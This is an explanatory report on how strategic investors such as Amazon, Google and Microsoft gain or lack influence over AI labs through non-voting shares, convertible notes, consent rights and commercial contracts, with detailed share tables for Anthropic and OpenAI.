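Hong Kong's stock exchange similarly lets investors who bought shares before a listing keep their special information rights only if the company gives the public the same information at the same time. The rule applied to the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed there in January 2026. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and develops its own models, had invested in both.

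The exhibits that Rijo described include Anthropic's investors' rights agreement. If it follows the usual pattern, any rights it gave Amazon and Google to receive budgets or inspect the company ended with the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their Class N shares as identical to the publicly traded shares except for voting and conversion. As shareholders, they are therefore entitled to no more information than someone who bought a single share on Nasdaq, unless another contract gives them more.

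Their commercial contracts continue, however. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic stated in its prospectus that its arrangements with cloud companies give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". This seems to mean that each company sees only the pricing and terms on its own platform, so Amazon would not learn what Google's customers pay.

Anthropic also warned that the cloud companies may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing products. Companies list many risks in a prospectus that may never materialize, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence that Amazon or Google has misused such insight. The pricing statement is stronger because Anthropic presented it as a fact about its existing arrangements.

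The listing made many of Anthropic's financing contracts public for the first time, with important parts blacked out. According to Rijo, the missing details include the price of computing, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity amounts attached to Amazon's. US securities rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as confidential and are not material to investors.

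Google and Anthropic privately agreed on targets that affect up to $30 billion of funding. When Anthropic publishes its quarterly revenue, any shareholder can compare it with earlier quarters and analysts' forecasts, but Google can also compare it with those targets.

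## Non-voting shares at Anthropic and elsewhere

Amazon and Google hold their combined 28% of Anthropic entirely in non-voting Class N shares. Non-voting shares are common at other companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a class of non-voting shares that trades at almost the same price as its voting shares, probably because Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes and would win anyway.

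### How non-voting shares work

A Class N share earns the same as a Class A share, the class the public buys on Nasdaq. If Anthropic paid a dividend of $1 a share, Amazon would collect about $1.9 billion. If another company bought Anthropic, holders of both classes should get the same price per share.

Class N has no vote "except as otherwise required by law". Under Delaware law, the main exception is a charter change that would harm the special rights of one class, which a majority of that class's holders must approve in a separate vote. For example, Anthropic would need the approval of Class N holders to permanently prevent their shares from converting into voting shares.

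Delaware courts read this exception narrowly. Owners of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap demanded a separate vote when the companies changed their charters to protect officers from some lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because the change took the same right to sue from every shareholder, not a right peculiar to the non-voting class.

Amazon and Google would dominate a separate vote of Class N. Anthropic's own subsidiary holds 846.8 million Class N shares, but Delaware law does not let a company vote its own stock through a subsidiary. Of the other Class N holdings that Anthropic has disclosed, Amazon has about 50% and Google about 45%. The two could therefore block any change aimed at their class but could not force Anthropic to act.

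Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot get votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but an unrelated pension fund that bought them would have one vote per share. Conversion helps Amazon get a full price, since a buyer might pay less for shares that could never vote. It also increases the number of voting shares as the strategic partners sell.

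### Google's and Amazon's stakes before the listing

In March 2025, the New York Times reported on court filings from the US government's antitrust case against Google's search business. The filings showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Britain's merger regulator had found in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

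The exact cap is 14.99%, according to *Adding it Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Google invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing and ended up with roughly the same percentage stake as in early 2025, so its later investments must have roughly offset dilution from Anthropic's new share sales.

Amazon first invested in Anthropic by buying $8 billion of convertible notes, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), and converted some into non-voting preferred stock in early 2026. It bought another $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing. Neither the notes nor the preferred stock gave Amazon a vote. Newsquawk adds that this structure has historically kept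 such deals out of formal merger review.

Amazon did not publish what percentage of Anthropic it owned during this period. Fortune reported in June 2026 that estimates based on Amazon's accounts put the stake in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic's prospectus later showed that it was near the low end of that range.

### The $26 billion private placement

At the listing, Amazon's and Google's earlier investments became Class N common stock, except for some of Amazon's notes. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google but not Amazon, also bought new Class N shares at the public price of $83. The figures below come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a breakdown of the final prospectus.

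| Buyer | Paid | Class N shares bought | Other business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Rents it chips and cloud capacity; resells Claude |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Makes AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | Supplies chips under a July 2026 agreement |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Leases it equipment for about $125.2 billion over five years |
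| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Makes memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Has a cloud contract worth at least $47.2 billion to June 2033 |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Belongs to the manufacturer of most advanced AI chips |

The seven buyers together got only about 2.4% of Anthropic. They had promised fixed amounts of money, so a higher share price meant fewer shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) shows that Google expected about 135.1 million shares at $74 each but got 14.6 million fewer at $83. Under its contract, Google would also get fewer shares if the purchase took it over an ownership threshold, with a note covering the rest of the money.

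Some of the $26 billion came from earlier commitments. Zinner explains that Google's purchase reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards the $5 billion it had already agreed to invest. Anthropic gained by getting this money at once, without having to meet the conditions attached to it.

The buyers did not agree to a lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after a listing. US securities law still restricts how soon they can resell shares bought privately. When they sell to outsiders, the shares will become voting stock.

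The prospectus lists Amazon at 14.6% and Google at 13.4%, but both figures are slightly out of date. The day after trading began, Anthropic announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million Class A shares, which brings Amazon down to about 14.5% and Google to about 13.3%.

### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

Amazon's remaining notes are valuable because Anthropic fixed their conversion prices years ago. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon bought them. Just before the listing, Amazon had $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of $3.37 each. At $83 a share, the notes were worth about $152.8 billion.

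Most of the notes remain as loans because Amazon chose to keep the 12% limit on conversion at the listing.

| Amazon's position at the listing | Shares | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| From its preferred stock | 1,643.7 million | 12.4% |
| From notes converted at the listing | 292.8 million | 2.2% |
| Total held | 1,936.5 million | 14.6% |
| Notes not yet converted | 1,547.7 million | None until they convert |
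| Total if all the notes converted | 3,484.1 million | 23.6% |

The last percentage is lower than a simple addition would suggest, because converting the notes also creates 1,547.7 million new shares.

Amazon holds 14.6% despite a 12% cap, almost certainly because the two percentages use different totals. The 14.6% is Amazon's portion of the 13.22 billion shares that existed straight after the listing. On that count, Amazon's preferred stock alone came to 12.4%, so the cap would have prevented it from converting any notes. Yet Amazon converted notes into nearly 293 million shares.

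The cap therefore probably uses a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. If Amazon converted as many notes as it could, the total would be about 16.1 billion shares, since 1.94 billion is 12% of that. This is plausible because the widest count in the prospectus, which includes Amazon's unconverted notes, is 18.14 billion. The cap may instead ignore some of Amazon's shares, such as those it bought in 2026. In either case, the cap limits when notes can convert and does not force Amazon to sell anything it already owns.

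The unconverted notes are now called "rollover notes". They convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, which can happen when Anthropic issues shares to others or when Amazon sells some of its shares. If Amazon sold 500 million shares for about $40 billion, it could convert notes into roughly the same number of shares and hold the same percentage as before.

If the notes mature without converting, Anthropic repays them in cash. The repayment would be about $5 billion at the average conversion price, while the shares from conversion would have been worth around $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon would surely waive the cap or sell shares to avoid this. Since Amazon can waive the cap itself, it is choosing to stay below it, probably because a larger holding would attract more attention from regulators and accountants.

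The notes also distort Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic treats them as a debt that grows with its share price, and Cape Fear Advisors found that this produced a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.5 billion to the debt. At the end of September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

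### Anthropic's five share classes

Two of Anthropic's five classes carry money and the other three carry only votes.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
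| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

General votes cover the three directors the Trust does not elect and most other questions put to shareholders. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the 50.1% attached to Class F. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adding the founders' and the Trust's powers as percentages makes no sense, because they apply to different votes.

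A majority of the seven founders must agree on how to vote their share. If they cannot, it votes in the same proportions as Class A, Lichtenberg reported. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas Class T has no expiry date.

Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, according to Rijo. OpenAI or Google therefore could not gain votes at Anthropic by hiring its staff.

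### Who gains when large holders do not vote

Suppose Anthropic had 70 Class A shares and 30 Class N shares, which is close to the real proportion if we leave out the shares held by Anthropic's own subsidiary. An investor with seven Class A shares would own 10% of that class. Class A has 49.9% of general votes, so the investor would have about 5% of general votes.

| Holding | Share of profits | Share of Class A | Share of general votes |
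|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Class A shares, with 30 Class N shares in issue | 7% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 7 Class N shares | 7% | None | None |
| 7 Class A shares, if all 100 shares were Class A | 7% | 7% | 3.5% |

Every Class A holder's voting power rises by the same proportion when Amazon and Google don't vote. The investor with seven shares has 43% more voting power than if everyone held Class A.

The founders gain too, because they also own Class A shares. According to the October filing, each had about 240 million, and together they held about a fifth of the class. That gives them nearly 10% of general votes on top of the 50.1% from Class F, or about 60% in total. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Class F would still keep its 50.1% afterward.

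For now, the lack of votes on Class N shares makes almost no difference to the outcome of shareholder decisions. If Amazon and Google swapped their Class N shares for Class A, they would together have about 15% of general votes, and the founders could still outvote everyone else. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

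Non-voting status would matter much more if the founders' share of the vote expired. Class A alone would then decide every general vote, and the investor with seven shares would have 10% instead of 5%. If Amazon and Google held voting shares then, they would together have about 30% of the votes, probably enough to decide many contests for the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The same would be true if the founders deadlocked on a vote. Class N prevents this for as long as Amazon and Google keep their shares.

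### Who can override the Trust

When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the threshold. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might own enough of the company to supply most of that majority, which would make the Trust weaker than it looked.

In an October 2026 post, loops found nothing in the charter in force before the listing that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Anthropic to convert Class T shares into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. From this, loops presumed that any way to bypass the trustees was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

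Anthropic published that agreement with its listing documents about three weeks later. Mowshowitz interprets these newer documents to mean that the founders and employees can together override the Trust. This doesn't contradict loops, who was describing an older charter and expected Anthropic to replace it. If Mowshowitz is right, the critics' main fear no longer applies, because Amazon and Google have no part in the override.

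Class N holders would probably have no legal right to a separate vote on abolishing the Trust either. Abolishing it would change who elects Anthropic's directors, but Class N holders never had a say in that, so their claim would be weak under the Fox and Snap ruling.

The employees are a less reliable check on the founders than they might seem, because they may well trust the founders, who run the company, more than they trust four trustees most of them have never met. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with Sam Altman against the nonprofit board in November 2023, and a similar dispute at Anthropic might go the same way. But the founders still need the employees' support, and they could lose it if they tried to drop a safety commitment that the staff cared about.

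Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because it will still elect a majority of the board and the founders' share will no longer exist.

Amazon and Google may still be able to go to court to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, groups of shareholders could do this if they had owned enough of the company's equity for long enough. That test depended on equity, not votes, so Class N holders might qualify if it is still in the agreement. They could then make the trustees follow the agreement, but they could not rewrite it.

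### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Non-voting shares can also make up a far larger part of a company. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares data that labs use to train their models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and took some of his staff with him, but stayed on Scale's board.

Meta had a senior employee, Wang, on Scale's board, even though its shares did not let it elect a director. Wang owed Scale the same duties as any other director, and Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

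Some customers were not reassured. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Scale's data projects could reveal what a lab was trying to teach its next model, and Meta was a competitor. The following month Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff.

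Scale's customers seem to have thought that the lack of a vote didn't matter, but their worry probably came mostly from the size of the stake and Wang's new job. By contrast, Amazon and Google each own less than 15% of Anthropic, and neither has hired its chief executive. Anthropic's customers have also shown no sign of leaving because of who owns its shares.

### Whether non-voting shares remove influence

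The case that non-voting shares limit investors' influence is fairly strong if influence means formal power. Amazon and Google cannot elect a director of Anthropic, help to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust or vote for a takeover. They also can't build up a voting bloc while they wait for the founders to retire. Founders who worry about a supplier gaining control of their company have good reason to insist on such shares.

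The opposing view is that non-voting shares remove only the investor influence that outsiders can easily see. Anthropic gives this view some support. Lichtenberg reported that the company describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study of these partnerships when she chaired the agency, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators.

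Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock. On the same day, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, which helped Microsoft compete against Netscape. Microsoft gained this advantage through a commercial agreement, and voting rights would have added little.

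A non-voting holder can also put pressure on a company by selling. Amazon has about 1.7 times as many Anthropic shares as there are in the public offering, so even a hint that it planned to sell quickly could push the price down. A lower price would hurt Anthropic's employees and make the company's next share sale more expensive. It would also hurt Amazon, so the threat would not be very credible unless the two companies had already fallen out badly.

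The second view seems more accurate for Anthropic today, mostly because Class F lets the founders win every general vote on their own. Amazon and Google therefore gave up votes that would not have changed any result, though those votes could matter if the founders leave. For now, Anthropic's other protections, such as the Trust's power over the board, do more to limit investors than non-voting shares do. But Zinner is right that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

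Non-voting shares also make it harder for outsiders to track large investors. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the prospectus sections on major shareholders and related parties depend on who holds voting securities, so they leave out Amazon and Google. Investors in US-listed companies must normally report a holding of more than 5%, and any important change in it, but only for voting shares. Alphabet's accounts refer to Anthropic only as "a private company", while Amazon names it. If Amazon sold a large part of its stake, Anthropic's other shareholders might not find out until Amazon published its next quarterly report.

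## Consent rights and the terms strategic investors hold in OpenAI since 2025

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but can block almost none of its decisions. Microsoft could not elect any of OpenAI's directors either, but it held a consent right, so OpenAI needed its permission to restructure in 2025. Microsoft received a lot in return for agreeing.

### How a consent right works

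Consent rights often cover dissolving the company, changing the terms of the investors' shares, paying dividends, taking out large loans and changing the size of the board, as well as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of existing ones. The investor can block these decisions but cannot force the company to make them, and generally doesn't have to give a reason unless the terms require it.

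The terms also specify who can withhold consent. Sometimes they name a single investor. In other cases the right belongs to a class of shares, and the company needs approval from the holders of, for example, 60% of that class. An investor with more than 40% of the class can then block a decision alone, while an investor with 30% needs other holders to withhold approval too.

An investor can use a veto over one decision to get concessions on others. Suppose that restructuring by 31 December is worth $10 billion to a lab, and one investor has to approve it. The investor could ask for a cloud contract that costs the lab $6 billion, and the lab would still be $4 billion better off if it agreed. But the investor also has reason not to ask for too much. With a 27% stake in the lab, it would lose about $2.7 billion if the restructuring failed, and the lab might sue or take its future business elsewhere.

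Delaware made it easier in 2024 to grant consent rights by private contract. That February, its Court of Chancery struck down much of an agreement that required Moelis & Company, an investment bank, to get its founder's approval for 18 categories of decision. The judge held that such broad limits on a board belonged in the charter. Delaware's legislature responded by adding Section 122(18) to its corporation law, which took effect in August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain steps without approval. The company must get something in return, and the contract cannot contain terms that would be illegal in a charter. Directors still owe their usual duties when they sign such a contract.

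OpenAI Group became a Delaware corporation in October 2025, after this change, so an investor could hold a strong veto over the company's decisions even if the charter does not mention it.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can block

The best public example of a consent list at an AI lab belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the steps for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval:

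- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the charter article that states its mission
- selling or merging the company, or selling material assets
- issuing more Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds
- creating shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B shares
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights as holder of Class N

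OpenAI's Class N shares carry the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors, and the Foundation keeps its approval rights only while it holds those shares. OpenAI's Class N is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name.

The list does not cover budgets, prices, cloud contracts or the choice of chief executive. It also does not cover raising money, provided any new shares carry no vote on directors. The Foundation cannot veto these decisions under the list, but it can influence them in other ways because it chooses the board.

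The attorney general has a weaker right than the Foundation, which can block a plan by refusing to sign it. The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. He can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. If he objects, he has to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval

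Before October 2025, investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). But the 2019 memo required their approval for changes to the arm's structure, and Microsoft had contributed enough capital to block those changes on its own. Microsoft's Michael Wetter acknowledged at the Musk trial that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the for-profit arm's capital and had effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, according to GeekWire.

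Bass and Ghaffary reported in *Microsoft is key holdout for OpenAI restructuring plan* (May 2025) that OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors were the only owners with a direct role in approving the restructuring. One of their sources said Microsoft was the only investor negotiating with OpenAI. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its charitable parent.

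### What each side wanted in 2025

OpenAI wanted to replace its investors' capped claims on profits with ordinary shares, which new investors preferred. In December 2024 it proposed letting the for-profit company run the business and leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work. In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would stay in control instead. Microsoft still did not approve the restructuring. Bass and Ghaffary reported that Microsoft wanted to protect its investment and was negotiating its licence, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its future stake at the same time.

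Muppidi and Holmes report in *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder* that OpenAI offered Microsoft a stake of roughly 33% if Microsoft gave up its rights to future profits. The talks were then in their eighth month.

The hardest issue was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* describes as AI that outperforms humans at most economically useful tasks. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that under the old contract, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft was selling products built on that technology, so it had reason to want the clause changed. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was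 withholding approval of the restructuring in order to get the clause removed.

Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access* reported that SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion if OpenAI and Microsoft reached no deal by the end of 2025. SoftBank presumably set the deadline to push OpenAI to restructure, but it also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, because every month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing the money.

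The reports about Microsoft's tactics rely on anonymous sources. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. His testimony is compatible with the reports, since Microsoft could get concessions by delaying its answer for several months. Some of Microsoft's demands were closely connected to the restructuring. OpenAI was asking it to exchange one financial claim for another, and any investor would have bargained over the price. The AGI clause and the right to sell OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had much less to do with the exchange of shares, so they are better examples of an investor trading its veto for something else.

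### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would own roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $135 billion. Its old claims had a combined cap of about $92 billion, part of which was due to rise each year. On paper, the new shares were therefore already worth more than the old claims could have paid for some time, and their value was not capped.

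Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. That is close to the 33% in OpenAI's reported offer, so Microsoft seems to have gained little extra equity by holding out, though it did better on technology.

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches AGI, subject to safety guardrails. It can also use OpenAI's research, the confidential methods behind its models, until 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first. The research rights include models that OpenAI develops only for internal use. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, limits on computing power apply, though Microsoft described these as far above what developers used for the leading models of the time.

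An independent panel of experts must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI before the claim affects its contract with Microsoft, so OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's rights by its own declaration. The panel therefore holds something like a consent right. Transformer noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. If OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about whether AGI had been reached, the choice of experts could decide a dispute worth billions of dollars.

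Microsoft gave up several rights in return. It lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, which had allowed it to take the business before OpenAI went to another supplier. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so Microsoft exchanged an option on future contracts for one very large order. It also gave up any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and agreed that OpenAI could:

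- develop some products jointly with other companies
- release models with downloadable weights if they meet certain capability criteria
- give US national security agencies access to its models through any cloud

### The April 2026 revision

The new terms lasted six months. OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Microsoft's Azure, which became awkward when OpenAI agreed to a partnership with Amazon in February 2026. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

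Exclusivity works much like a consent right. OpenAI could not sell its API through Amazon's cloud unless Microsoft agreed, and Microsoft could ask for something in return. On 27 April, Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of these payments as what Microsoft received for giving up exclusivity.

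The table compares the terms that the two companies announced.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | To 2032; exclusive until AGI | To 2032; not exclusive |
| Licence to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 at the latest | Not mentioned |
| Sales through other clouds | API on Azure only until AGI, with an exception for national security; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
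| New products | No general rule announced | First on Azure, with an exception |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling OpenAI's products | None |

The amount of the cap is undisclosed (*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*). OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI, so the panel has less to decide. The panel may still matter for the research licence, because Microsoft (2026) announced no change to that part of the October agreement.

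OpenAI must launch products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities a product needs. Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them.

### What Microsoft can still block or inspect

It is not publicly known whether Microsoft still has a veto over OpenAI's transactions. Its old approval right belonged to the structure that OpenAI replaced in October 2025, and neither announcement mentions a new one. OpenAI could have granted one by contract under Delaware's 2024 law. The companies may have dropped the veto because it had just held up OpenAI's fundraising for most of a year, but that is a guess.

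Microsoft may also have some power over directors. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, reads the charter as letting two-thirds of shareholders dismiss directors of OpenAI Group, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held 27% and everyone else held 47%. If the Foundation opposed removing a director, the other investors could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft. Even with Microsoft, they would need about nine-tenths of all the shares outside the Foundation. Microsoft could therefore stop other investors from removing a director whom the Foundation supported, but it would find it very hard to remove one itself. If a removal did succeed, the Foundation would choose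 the replacement.

Microsoft's inspection rights are stronger. Its licences give it access to OpenAI's models and products, and to research while the research licence lasts. Neither company has announced whether Microsoft's right to place employees at OpenAI survived the restructuring. As a shareholder in a Delaware corporation, Microsoft can now also request records under Section 220, unless it waived that right.

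### Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia

Amazon's known rights at OpenAI are commercial. Insider Monkey reported that Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July 2026. Under the February partnership, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In return, AWS became the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large businesses. If Google wanted to offer Frontier on its cloud, OpenAI would presumably need Amazon's agreement, even though Microsoft no longer prevents this.

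SoftBank's clearest source of influence was its right to withhold money. This right differed from a veto because OpenAI could have gone ahead if it had found the $10 billion elsewhere. The right ended once SoftBank had paid in full.

SoftBank may have gained consent rights with the preferred shares it bought in 2026. OpenAI's description of all its shareholders as owning the same type of traditional stock is more accurate for October 2025 than for late 2026.

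If Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia all received the same class of preferred shares for their combined $110 billion, Amazon would hold about 45% of the class and the other two about 27% each. If listed decisions required approval from holders of 60% of the class, Amazon could block one alone, while SoftBank and Nvidia would have to act together. OpenAI is not publicly known to have such a rule.

Nvidia has no known consent right there. As with Amazon and SoftBank, this says little about what its private contracts contain.

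More of these terms may soon become public. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It would have to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did.

### Vetoes and daily decisions

Nadella told the jury in Musk's case that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control.

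Nadella's description is closer to the evidence. A veto over transactions matters only when the company proposes one of the listed transactions. Microsoft could stop OpenAI from merging, but it could not stop the board from dismissing Altman, and it had no known right to approve prices, staff or product releases. Piedmont Exedra describes a somewhat broader right to "participate" in major decisions that affected how Microsoft sold the technology, which could mean a vote or only a chance to comment. The FTC's study likewise found consultation rights in some partnerships.

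But Musk's lawyers had a point about influence. By agreeing to one transaction, Microsoft obtained terms that affected OpenAI's ordinary business for years, such as where OpenAI could sell its API and who could use its research. Microsoft exchanged some of those terms for others in April 2026. OpenAI must now take Azure into account whenever it launches a product, whether or not anyone from Microsoft attends its board meetings.

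Microsoft also earns much more from these commercial terms than a small investor could. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, citing Microsoft's annual report, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. That is about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid in by then, out of a $13 billion commitment. With that much revenue at stake, it made sense for Microsoft to use its veto to bargain for cloud and licensing contracts rather than a larger shareholding or a board seat.

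## How access turns into influence without a vote

Microsoft got better contracts from OpenAI in 2025 because it could block the restructuring. A board observer cannot block a decision and can affect one only by changing what the directors, or the managers who advise them, want to do. If the observer's employer also supplies the lab's money or chips, it is hard to tell whether the observer persuaded the lab or the lab went along because it needed her employer.

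### How a decision can change

Most board decisions start as a manager's draft. An investor that hears about the plan at that stage may have weeks to respond, while an observer who gets the board papers when the directors do may have only a few days. The investor can also use the time to prepare, but preparing gives it no influence over the lab.

The investor then needs a chance to speak before people commit themselves. Managers who have spent two months on a plan will defend it, and a director who has argued for it in front of colleagues will be reluctant to back down. Holloway's *Voting Rights*, a practitioners' guide, attributes observers' influence to their presence during board discussions. A phone call to the managers the week before probably has more influence, because they can still change the proposal.

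An observer seat makes such calls easier. The observer gets to know the directors and learns which are undecided. If she persuades one of them privately, he may raise her point at the meeting as his own, and the minutes will not mention her employer. An investor can have such contact without a seat, as Microsoft's chief executive did with Sam Altman in November 2023, but then it depends on someone at the lab wanting to talk.

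Some investors can back their opinion with a threat to stay out of the next funding round or to supply fewer chips. The threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost the investor little. A cloud company is unlikely to give up $2 billion of a lab's business over a decision that costs it $100 million. It could much more easily refuse a short-notice request for extra chips that its contract doesn't require it to supply.

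If managers expect an investor that is also their main supplier to object to a plan, they may change or drop it before the board sees it. The investor could have a great deal of influence this way without attending a meeting or making a request.

### Formal and real authority

The standard economic account of power without a vote is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person with the right to decide will often approve a proposal from someone who knows more, because she might pick something worse on her own. The better-informed person then has real authority.

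Their model has a principal, who can decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes proposals. They can choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each of them. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort.

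If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. That is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. She accepts, since the alternative is to guess or do nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

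*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort

The agent gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.4, *e* is 0.7, *α* is 0.6 and *B* is $100 million, he has real authority 42% of the time. The principal expects $65.2 million before the cost of her effort, compared with $40 million if she ignored him, so she gains by deferring to him. If she worked hard enough to raise *E* to 0.8, he would get his way at most 14% of the time, but her tighter control would also give him less reason to investigate.

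Principals defer more when they are busy or short of time. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it arrives, by which time they usually have to approve it.

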